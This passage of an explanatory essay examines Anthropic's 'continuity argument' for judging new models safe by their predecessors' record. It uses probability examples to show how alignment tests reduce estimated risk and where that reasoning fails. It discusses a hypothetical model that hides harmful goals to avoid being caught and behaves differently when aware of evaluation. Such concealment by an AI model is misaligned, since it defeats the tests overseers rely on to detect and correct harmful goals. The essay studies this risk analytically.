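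A model might also behave well because misbehaving would not yet benefit it. In its April assessment, Anthropic considers a model that has harmful goals but doesn't act on them because it can't risk getting caught. Such a model would have the same record of good behavior as a safe one. Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6, because it believes they were too bad at concealment to hide such goals without ever revealing them.

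### The case for relying on predecessors

The best defence of the comparison is what Anthropic calls the continuity argument. Earlier models were not good enough at deception to hide harmful goals throughout such heavy use, and someone would probably have noticed any they had. Nobody did, so the company's training tends not to produce harmful goals. The next model is trained in much the same way, so it is unlikely to have them either.

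This is stronger than saying that nothing has gone wrong so far, because it gives a reason to expect the next model to resemble the last. Without that reason, a run of safe models proves little. If a company had released 15 models without harmful goals, and each were an independent draw from the same process, that process could still produce harmful goals in as many as 18% of models.

Anthropic's August report lists other evidence: its attempts to deliberately train misaligned models, a review of the training process, and the alignment tests. Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. Suppose there is an 18% chance that a model has harmful goals, and a test would catch 80% of such models without false alarms. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 4%, and passing a second test of the same quality lowers it to about 0.9%.

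The second reduction depends on the tests failing for different reasons. A model that could fool the first test might fool the second in the same way, and the chance would stay at 4%. Both the tests and the record of past use depend on models being poor at concealment. The review of the training process depends less on this, so it is a valuable addition. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat better at covert action than previous models, though not by enough to change its rating.

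Defenders can also point out that every alternative is worse. No company can run a controlled trial of catastrophes, and a new model that replaces a similar old one may add little risk. Comparison with an old model works well for frequent faults, such as false statements or unnecessary refusals, because people have seen the old model's faults in ordinary use and the company can measure both models. It works least well for rare disasters and for behaviour a model might hide.

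Anthropic accepts that the continuity argument has limits. In its August report, it says its assessment could be wrong if models change suddenly as they grow, or if they are more aware of being evaluated than it believes. In April, it gave the argument less weight than before because the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between earlier releases. By the same reasoning, the substantial step that METR found in Mythos 5.2 is a reason to rely less on the record of earlier models.
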